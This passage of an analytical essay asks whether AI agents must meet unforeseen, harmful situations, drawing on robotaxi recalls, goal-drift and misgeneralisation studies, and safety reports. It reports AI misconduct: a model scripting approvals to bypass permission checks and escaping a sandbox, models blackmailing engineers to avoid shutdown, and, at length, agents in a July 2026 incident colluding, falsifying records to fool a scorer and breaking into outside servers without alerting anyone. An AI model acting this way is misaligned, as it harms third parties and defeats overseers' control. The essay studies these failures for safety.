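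A surprise can also hit a whole fleet at once, whereas simple versions of these estimates assume that events are independent. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they could not cope without working traffic signals. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Koopman's reply to a company that says 98% of its cars can handle such an event: with 1,000 cars on the road, 20 would be in trouble at the same moment. Those cars would all need help from a remote staff that may be large enough only for an ordinary day.

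### Three objections

One objection is that new situations need not make a system less safe. Waymo's cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers even while these surprises were happening. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable roads. That is about 3 crashes where people would have had about 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

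This persuades me that a system can be much safer than what it replaces and still encounter surprises. But Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the construction problem arose, and we can learn little from a good average about a disaster too rare to have happened yet. The objection is to step 2, that some unforeseen situations lead to serious harm, and doesn't affect step 1.

Designers can also restrict the *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which they allow a system to work. Waymo did this for floods and freeways. It is very effective at preventing failures that occur only in the excluded conditions, since a car that never uses a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane. The hospital could likewise let its agent make backups but not touch anyone's account, which would make the epidemic ward harmless.

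Restricting where a system operates makes it less useful, which creates pressure to loosen the restriction. Waymo restricted its freeway driving three times between April and November 2026, lifting the restriction in between because it wants to offer freeway trips. Some restrictions also depend on recognising the excluded condition in time, and a flood can arrive before the weather warning. Conditions can also change within the permitted domain. Still, for a narrow task in a stable setting, restricting the domain might reduce novelty to almost nothing, which is an exception to step 1. It helps much less with general-purpose agents, which people want because they can work almost anywhere.

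The objection I take most seriously is that experience and better models shrink the unknown. Even under Heaps' law, experience makes the next operation less likely to be new. Better understanding could do more, because a system that grasps why lanes are closed doesn't need a list of every way to close one. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. Something looked odd, so he slowed down, and then realised that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see. He handled this without any training for it. The number of situations a system cannot handle might therefore fall much faster than the number it has never met.

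It is unclear how far this has happened in driving. Koopman thinks that retraining sometimes fails to fix a known problem, and speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from examples. The school-bus record is consistent with this but doesn't establish the cause. In *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, Mobileye, which sells driving technology, uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that learning from data becomes harder when difficult cases are rare and many situations have several acceptable responses. It conjectures that deep networks would do even worse than the model. Neither source shows that progress stops. Koopman says that catching enough edge cases is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all, and that robotaxis meanwhile need remote assistants for the cases they can't handle. His forecast is pessimistic,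 but it allows for the number of unforeseen situations to shrink.

### The claim that the unknown never shrinks

Some defenders of substrate-needs convergence go further than Koopman. One has argued that learning more made things easier to control in earlier engineering, but that with advanced AI nobody can ever assume the number of relevant unknown factors will fall.

The claim that the world will always produce new situations could be literally true and still not be very worrying. If Heaps' law holds forever, infinitely many kinds of event are still to come, no matter how many have already occurred, but the chance of meeting a new one on the next operation keeps falling. To support a worrying conclusion, the claim has to be about how often relevant unknowns turn up or how much harm they do.

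Part of the case that the world keeps producing new situations is that any model used for control must be simpler than the world. Whoever builds the model has to leave things out, and can't be sure that none of them matter. The defender's example is the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier crashes of the same family of planes had led to closer control. The example shows that surprises can still happen under close scrutiny, but not that they stay as common. Aviation is also a strange place to look for evidence of that, since Koopman holds the industry up as a model of how to make complex systems safe.

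Another part of the argument is that adding components to a system exponentially increases the possible interactions between them. This is true, but most of those interactions may never occur or may be harmless. A critic in the same debate replied that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by keeping well within the systems' limits and paying for backups. The other side answered that this works in aeronautics because the code isn't constantly changing.

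That answer is a large concession. If backups and redundancy work when the code stays the same, then for an agent that never changes, the claim has little support beyond the fact that the world changes, and designers can at least try to keep up with that. They can also check whether they are succeeding. If the share of new events in the hospital's log fell from 2% to 0.2% over ten years, that would be decent evidence that the unknown was shrinking, at least for the kinds of event that the log distinguishes. The defenders' main reason for expecting otherwise is that advanced AI keeps learning, so the system changes while engineers are trying to understand it.

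## How an AI system's own changes and actions produce new situations

If the hospital's agent, like real agents, acts on the hospital, keeps notes, gets upgrades and works alongside other programs, it would meet new situations even if the outside world stood still, because its makers tested an earlier version of it in the hospital as it was then. A self-caused shift can arise in four ways: people and machines react to what the system does, its memory or weights change, a new model replaces it, or it interacts with many other agents. These changes don't prove step 1 by themselves, since some of them stabilize.

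### Others react to what the system does

The nurses who share passwords because the agent closes accounts too readily are an example of how an AI system's own actions can produce a new situation. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) study the same problem in a setting simple enough to analyze mathematically, where vehicles try to avoid hitting one another.

Each vehicle predicts where the others will be over the next second and keeps a safety margin in case the prediction is wrong. A statistical method called *conformal prediction* sets the margin. Say the engineers have recorded 99 encounters and want the margin to be wide enough 90% of the time. They take the worst prediction error from each encounter, sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest, and use the 90th as the margin. The worst error in the next encounter then has at least a 90% chance of falling within the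 margin. This guarantee holds however the other drivers decide what to do, as long as the next encounter comes from the same mix as the 99 on record.

It doesn't, because the engineers recorded those encounters while the vehicle was driving without a margin. Once it keeps one, it swings wider or brakes earlier and other vehicles respond, so the recorded errors no longer match the traffic it meets. Binny and Dixit's remedy is to repeat the process until the margin stops changing. In each round, the vehicle drives with the latest margin, and the engineers record new encounters and recompute the margin.

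Whether this cycle of adjustments stops depends on how much the traffic changes when the margin changes, and how much the recomputed margin changes when the traffic does. If the product of these two sensitivities is less than 1, the process settles at the same stable point wherever it starts. With a product of 0.5, a change of one metre in the margin leads to a change of at most 50 cm in the next round, then 25 cm, and so on, so all the later changes together can't exceed another metre. If the product is 1 or more, the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and the margin might settle or swing back and forth.

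Binny and Dixit tried this in simulation. With two vehicles, only one of which kept a margin, a single calibration made the margin too wide. The other vehicle strayed outside it only 0.3% of the time, when 15% was allowed, and the two sometimes blocked each other's way. With three vehicles that all kept margins, a single calibration made the margins far too narrow, and vehicles strayed outside them 40% of the time, when the target was 10%. So an engineer who knows only that the data are out of date can't tell whether the margin is too wide or too narrow.

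Four rounds of recalibration brought the three-vehicle figure down to 11%, and by then the margins were changing so little that the procedure's stopping rule was met. When Binny and Dixit continued anyway, the margins began to move again, which suggests that the apparent equilibrium was unstable. Anyone who had stopped when the rule was met would have concluded that the margins had settled. A version that also retrained the predictor in each round did better, reaching 7% with no collisions.

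Recalibration would be harder for the hospital than for the simulated vehicles. It needs data from each new policy, including the bad ones. In the two-vehicle runs, collisions fell from 42.5% to zero after the first round, rose to 6.5% after the second, and were down to 0.5% by the fourth. Those crashes harmed no one because they were simulated, but the hospital would be learning from real nurses who were locked out of cabinets. The theorem also assumes that others always respond to a given margin in the same way, whereas hospital staff turn over and find new workarounds. A stable point can also be a bad one. In Binny and Dixit's model it comes with a safety guarantee because the margin fits the traffic there, but a ward where every nurse uses the same password could be stable for years.

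### Its memory or weights change

A language model's *context* is the text it can use when producing its next output, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. Space is limited, so the software around an agent regularly replaces older text with a short summary, which is called *compaction*. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether rules survive compaction. In one task, an assistant has a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, does a long stretch of harmless work, and is then asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer.

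Across nine such tasks and seven models, no model broke a rule that was still in its context. After the context had been compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule 30% of the time, and the two worst models broke it 59% of the time. The cause was fairly clearly that some summaries left the rule out. Violations stayed at 0% when the summary kept the rule and rose to 38% when it didn't. Compaction most affected rules specific to one organisation, since models refuse to do things like leak a customer's social security number even without a rule against it.

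The hospital's agent could easily fail this way. Suppose a manager tells it, after the trouble in year eleven, to leave the epidemic ward's accounts alone. A month later, its summary lists the updates it still has to install but omits the instruction, so the agent no longer has its rules in view as it did when it passed the tests.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short and wrote every final request so that carrying it out would break the rule, which means his 30% is not a rate for ordinary use. Copying the rule back in after each compaction took only about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and brought violations back to 0%. Engineers can easily provide for this problem once someone has noticed it.

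Lasting memory can do damage even when nothing is lost from it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down the strategies that worked. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% when it could see its notes, although its weights had not changed. In another test, a medical agent whose records showed that past patients had responded well to reassurance advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply.

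Changes to the weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained themselves on problems they generated, and all of them became less safe. In two models that they tested every ten steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps of training. These were open-weight models practising coding and planning, and the training presumably did not reward them for refusing harmful requests. A developer might well avoid much of the decline by mixing in safety training, but would first have to know that it was needed.

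### A new model replaces it

Any hospital that uses AI for thirty years will replace its model along the way, and each replacement raises the question of how far evidence about the old model applies to the new one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) addresses this question in assessing the risks of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. Part of Anthropic's case for the model's safety is that its earlier models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals and that it made this one in much the same way. But Anthropic gave that argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases.

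The new model also inherits the old one's notes. In one of Chen's experiments, a model called GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries written by another model, DeepSeek. Testing GLM only with its own summaries would have led the hospital to badly underestimate how often the model would break the rules after a handover.

A system can also help to build its successor. Anthropic already uses Mythos Preview to help generate data and train models. It has assessed several dangers, including that a model might poison the training data of later ones, and judged the overall risk to be very low. Researchers have used proofs about self-modification to study whether a system could show in advance that its successor is safe, which is a much stronger requirement than any company sets for an upgrade today.

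### It interacts with many other agents

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of how agents fail, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) say that interacting agents behave in ways nobody can predict from their individual properties. Binny and Dixit's third vehicle is a small example, since every vehicle was adjusting to others that were adjusting to it. With thousands of agents, nobody could measure all the sensitivities that determine whether these adjustments settle.

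Agents can also work together to get around controls that would stop any one of them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's tests, describes an earlier version that tried to start a second agent with no permission checks. The software blocked this, so the model started an agent with the normal checks and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent asked for permission. Anthropic recorded this general kind of behaviour in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been in contact.

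Figures for long-run drift in groups of agents are much less reliable. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects, from a simulation rather than from agents in real use, that drift could affect nearly half of long-running agents and cut their task success by 42%. Supporters of substrate-needs convergence add that evolution would act on such groups, which is a separate claim about where the changes lead.

### Experiments on drift

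*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch. The drift score was roughly the share of the budget that should have gone to the right stocks but didn't, so 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift.

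With plain instructions, agents told to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, and its only lapse was a slight tendency to keep the old ones.

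Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length removed most of the drift, so length alone did not cause it. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of those replies. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant, but the explanation fits Shao and colleagues' finding that an agent's own notes can mislead it.

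In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on newer models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found essentially no drift over 30 quarters. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini and gave it the record of that model's drift. Several models that had been steady on their own now drifted, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the right goal. In a longer version, only GPT-5.1 did. The others could usually work out the goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The exact pattern may not generalise, because all the takeovers in the first test used a single GPT-4o mini record, but a hospital that upgrades its AI system also has a stronger model take over from a weaker one.

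Even as models improve, a record of bad behavior may still influence what they do next. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview has a more stable character than earlier models in long conversations. But when outside testers gave it a record in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

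In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout, with arguments against the rule placed in code comments. In one setting, the rule was to save time by not rechecking users' credentials, and the comments contained appeals for more security. GPT-5 mini always followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it always broke it. The other two models, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, hardly drifted in this setting. Across the study, the models drifted mostly towards security and privacy, though Grok drifted away from privacy when the comments contained arguments for doing so.

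An agent might depart from its instructions in a way its employer welcomes, such as when it stops cutting corners on security because its colleagues' comments warn against it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that evaluators have no agreed standard for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives. Without one, a drift score shows that the agent departed from its instructions, but not whether it should have.

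*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most optimistic result. The researchers measured how far the responses of three open-weight models moved away from what GPT-4.1 would have said if it kept the original goal in mind. The gap levelled off instead of growing, and reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced it, by up to 30% for one model. Their explanation has the same form as the theorem about vehicles. If something pulls the model back harder the further it strays, the gap settles where the pull and the random disturbances balance.

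This usefully challenges the idea that drift must accumulate, but the conversations lasted only about ten turns. Dongre and colleagues' main statistical evidence for the pull is that large gaps tended to be followed by smaller ones. Random noise would produce the same pattern, since an unusually high reading is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Even Arike and colleagues' longest runs were only a little over 100,000 tokens, whereas by their account agents produce millions on tasks that take a human expert an hour. The experiments are good evidence that drift over short runs is common in weaker models, rarer in newer ones and often easy to reduce, but they reveal very little about what happens over years.

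### Whether capability helps

A more capable agent should foresee more situations, and the newer models' steadiness in the investment test is consistent with this. But people also give a more capable agent more tasks, and it finds more ways of doing them, so its designers have more situations to foresee.

In its system card, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on nearly every measure it has, but also thinks the model probably poses more alignment-related risk than any it released before. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Capable models can do more damage when they go wrong, they use methods that are harder for people to follow, and people watch them less because they usually do well.

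Early versions of an Anthropic model misbehaved in ways that ranged from minor to alarming. A researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation running on a server, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told another version to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic had spent 24 hours checking the model for alignment problems before letting staff use it as an agent, but the worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The company retrained the model several times and found the final version much better. It judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

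Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to the mountain guide comparison, arguing that climbers choose their mountain, while most people will be more like passengers on an aircraft with AI as its engine. The objection is fair about who bears the risk, but it doesn't address the claim that wider use can outweigh greater care. The comparison also illustrates a point they pass over, that most of the extra risk comes from what people decide to do with the capability. A climber with an expert guide can still choose an easy climb, and a hospital can give a better agent the same narrow job as the old one.

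Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring at least three things: how many operations the agent performs in a year, what share of them involve an unforeseen situation, and how often such a situation leads to serious harm. Multiplying them gives the expected number of times a year that the agent causes serious harm. Suppose the old agent performs a million operations a year, 1 in 10,000 involves an unforeseen situation, and 1 in 1,000 of those leads to serious harm. The old agent then causes serious harm once every ten years on average. Suppose its successor is a tenth as likely to cause serious harm in each unforeseen situation, but performs ten million operations a year on more varied work, where 1 in 5,000 involves something unforeseen. The successor then causes serious harm once every five years on average.

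Anthropic says that even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, and it counts a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. It doesn't say how many of those incidents arose in situations its designers hadn't foreseen, or how often the previous model would have caused trouble if staff had trusted it with the same work.

A proper comparison would run both the old agent and the new one on both the old job and the wider one, to separate the effect of capability from the effect of scope. Every run would need the same test for what counts as unforeseen and the same level of detail in its logs. To measure how many new situations the agent itself causes, a hospital group could let it act at some sites while at similar ones it only made recommendations and people did the work. If new kinds of event occurred more often where the agent acted, it probably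 caused the difference. The runs would have to be long, since Anthropic's worst cases came from long sessions that its tests could not easily imitate. Serious failures would still be too rare to count at a handful of hospitals, so the group would also have to count near misses and estimate how many could have ended in harm.

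## When an unforeseen situation leads to harm

Most unforeseen situations do no damage. For example, a hospital's agent may get its first request to open a one-day account for a visiting chaplain, and open it without causing any harm. Step 2 of the argument says that some unforeseen situations lead to serious harm. For that to happen, the system has to act when it should have stopped, and its action has to be competent but either aimed at the wrong thing or free of limits that people took for granted. Everyone who could have intervened also has to miss the problem until it is too late, and the effect has to be hard or impossible to reverse.

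The epidemic ward meets all four conditions: the agent didn't ask anyone, it efficiently applied a rule that made no sense there, nobody was on the ward to notice, and the next patients may need medicine within minutes. Clumsy mistakes can do damage too, as when the Waymo car slowed down and drove into the flood, but people tend to notice clumsy mistakes sooner.

The chance that an unforeseen situation causes serious harm is therefore a product:

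P(serious harm) = P(acts) × P(wrong, if it acts) × P(missed, if wrong) × P(serious, if missed)

Suppose the agent carries on in half of all unforeseen situations, a tenth of those actions are wrong, staff miss a fifth of the wrong ones, and a tenth of the missed ones do serious damage. Then 1 in 1,000 unforeseen situations leads to serious damage, the same rate as in the earlier comparison of an old agent with its successor. But each rate has to be measured only among the cases left by the earlier steps, and a hospital that multiplies overall averages instead can get a badly wrong answer. Staff may catch four in five of the agent's mistakes in general and almost none of those it makes in empty wards. In year eleven, the agent was misled because the ward was empty, and nobody saw what it had done for the same reason.

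### How serious the harm has to be

Step 2 is easy or hard to defend depending on how bad the harm has to be. Four grades are enough here:

- A nuisance costs somebody a little time, as when a printer loses its account for a morning.
- Repairable harm is expensive but leaves no lasting damage. The records system fails for two days, say, and the hospital sends patients elsewhere.
- Irreversible harm to some people includes any death.
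- A catastrophe does damage from which a whole society, or humanity, cannot recover.

Nobody disputes step 2 when the harm is only a nuisance, since all software causes nuisances. Unforeseen situations have also led to irreversible harm to individuals. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

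The dispute is about catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count three outcomes as existential: extinction, irreversible collapse, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's future. By their definitions, even a civilisation-scale disaster is not existential if people survive, keep a say in their future and can rebuild. For an AI system's failure to lead to one of the three existential outcomes, its effects usually have to spread widely, people have to fail to stop them, and recovery has to fail too. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence, and they point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so some may be able to adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

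This is a fair demand, and nobody has met it in full. But a clean record so far is weak evidence against catastrophe, because the systems people worry about would be more capable than any built to date. People could also permanently lose influence without an accident, by handing decisions over many years to machines that mostly make them well. An argument about unforeseen situations doesn't account well for that possibility.

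### Skills that carry over when goals do not

In 2022 two groups of researchers clearly demonstrated how competent action can go wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

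This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in a new situation, while its skills carry over intact. A badly chosen reward is a different fault. In a well-known boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, because the targets earned points. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" worked equally well in the training levels, so tests on similar levels could not have shown which goal the agent had learned. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but a designer has to think of doing this.

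*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost points. The researchers also gave the language model Gopher worked examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for two missing numbers. When given a problem with no missing numbers, Gopher still asked a needless question before answering.

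These were toys, and language models now start with far more knowledge of what people want, but the ambiguity remains. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles they should follow, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. The same good examples can fit more than one rule, and a model's earlier training influences which one it learns. That is worrying for anyone who relies on examples alone, but it also means developers can adjust the earlier training.

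*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the most detailed study of what carries over from training to new situations. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats. When a model acted through software tools, the paper argues, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

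Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits, so it mostly made the problem harder to detect. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour only reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. Another approach was to train on conversations in which the model gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This matched the larger set's test score with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and gave the best overall result on the audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

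So alignment training can improve behaviour in situations it did not include, and teaching reasons seems to work better than teaching responses. The experiments used older models, chosen partly because their training data could not have included descriptions of the test, and the audits could only measure failures their designers had thought of. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalized in one family of problems, whereas Lindsey describes how such training tends to turn out.

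Skills can also fail when conditions change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small tool-using agents until they were nearly perfect at simple map queries and calculations, then changed four things: how users phrased requests, which tools were available and how they worked, what the tools returned, and the subject of the task. For example, a tool might keep its name while its description now forbade using it, or it might return nothing without a warning. A mistake at one step could also lead to mistakes at later ones, because the agent chose each action based on everything that had happened so far.

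Agents got worse whichever way Lv and colleagues had trained them. Those that had learned by imitating examples kept using familiar tool names and sequences. Those that had learned by trial and reward understood the tools better but were poor at recognising when a task was impossible, a problem the researchers call "boundary blindness" and attribute to rewards that favour reaching the goal. The finding came from a small model and toy tasks, and might not have mattered much if something similar had not happened on a far larger scale in July 2026.

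### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products to see what the models could do.

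The arrangement rested on three assumptions: each agent would stay inside its *sandbox*, a sealed-off virtual computer without internet access; the agents would work separately; and an agent with an impossible task would fail it and do nothing worse. The last assumption mattered because the benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

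All three assumptions failed. Two evaluators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent judged its task impossible and left a request for help on a server that all the agents fetched software from. Other agents found the request and replied. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

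Within hours the agents had worked out how to obtain any flag by cheating, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the result. But they had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their records and disqualify them. They therefore began large joint projects to deceive this nonexistent check. As part of one project, some of them turned to Hugging Face, hoping to learn more about the scorer. They found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed, and on 11 July they broke into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part.

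Many of the agents had recognised that this was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But a few refused to join, and when one agent proposed emailing a stranger to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation.

On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. An alert that day led staff to discover the activity, eleven days after the agents had re-established contact.

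The agents had run their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and some private data. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the data consisted of five customer datasets, apparently related to the benchmark, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in software it had released. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Most of this harm can be repaired, but agents had also copied some private data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of recalling data once it has been public.

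Some of the finer details are uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many millions of words long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI models, which made mistakes. At least 96 of the records also contained commands that agents had deliberately falsified. The ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests and seem to have been meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But human investigators may well read the same records as the scorer, so they could be fooled too.

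### What nobody had foreseen

OpenAI had certainly foreseen that an agent might try to leave its sandbox, since sandboxes exist to prevent this, but not the particular flaws that let these agents out. Cheating on tests was also a known problem, as the boat race shows. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques. In these respects the break-in resembles the Waymo recalls, in which known dangers took forms that designers had not planned for.

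The messages between agents are a stranger case. Agents had been leaving notes for one another during training since May, and an internal team noticed some of them later that month. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and the evaluations resumed. If someone had told them that agents might or might not start communicating again, they would have had to check their design, so by the earlier test the situation was unforeseen, even though colleagues in the same company had already seen it. Many unforeseen situations may be like this. If so, staff could reduce their number by sharing what they know, without having to predict anything.

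The agents' cooperation has the best claim to be new in kind. They had separate tasks, but they divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says she had expected a few separate escapes or a single agent with helpers. Even so, there had been a clue, since OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, this looks like goal misgeneralisation outside the laboratory, in which a habit of cooperating that was useful in training carried over to settings where people didn't want it. The cheating has a simpler explanation, at least in part, which is that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheats.

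This sort of failure does not require a thousand agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real systems or the live internet during cybersecurity tests. The company blames weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

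Cotra says the Hugging Face attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that it could bring later, stronger models under its influence. Her forecast deserves attention because few people have read more of the evidence. But the attack supports only the early steps in the chain that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. It shows agents acting competently and without proper limits when they should have stopped, while the people in charge failed to notice. It does not show that people would be unable to stop or recover from something larger, though it isn't very reassuring about that either, since so many of the agents had stopped before anyone at OpenAI knew what they were doing.

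### Whether systems can fail safely

Engineers have a good reply to step 2. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train, and nobody has to foresee what will burst it. If AI agents also stopped safely whenever something went wrong, an unforeseen situation would usually cause no more than a delay.

Air brakes easily meet the two requirements for a catch-all provision, since a loss of pressure is easy to detect and a stationary train is usually safe. An agent that recognises trouble still has to choose to stop, and in July this choice was the main obstacle. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. Wijk and colleagues searched the records and found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, none of which did so. Some had reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to report, though they did not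 look for one.

Agents did defer, but often to other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. Training a system to ask before acting is of little use unless it also learns who has the authority to approve the action.

OpenAI later measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during these tasks. In some cases, the standard instructions and software of its public product cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These results are evidence that such failures can be avoided. However, OpenAI already understood this incident and had used that hindsight to make its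 monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour. The monitoring may also become less useful, since Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

OpenAI now plans to reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely. This addresses the fault directly, because an agent that gets no reward for stopping has an incentive to continue. But a habit of stopping can also misgeneralise, as it did when Gopher asked a needless question. If the hospital's agent performs a million operations a year and asks about the 2% that are new to it, staff will get about 55 questions a day and will soon approve them without reading them.

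Stopping can also do harm. A robotaxi that halts in a blackout may block an ambulance, and an agent that freezes during a cyberattack leaves the attacker free to continue. Even a procedure for reaching safety can injure someone. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it carried out its procedure for pulling over after a collision. The procedure was sensible for most collisions but did not account for a person trapped under the car.

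Some protections, such as suspending accounts before deleting them, don't depend on the agent's judgement. They are probably the strongest version of the engineers' reply, because they limit the damage whether or not anyone recognises the danger. They work better against mistakes than against an agent that is looking for a way round them. The sandboxes were protections of this kind, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside them.

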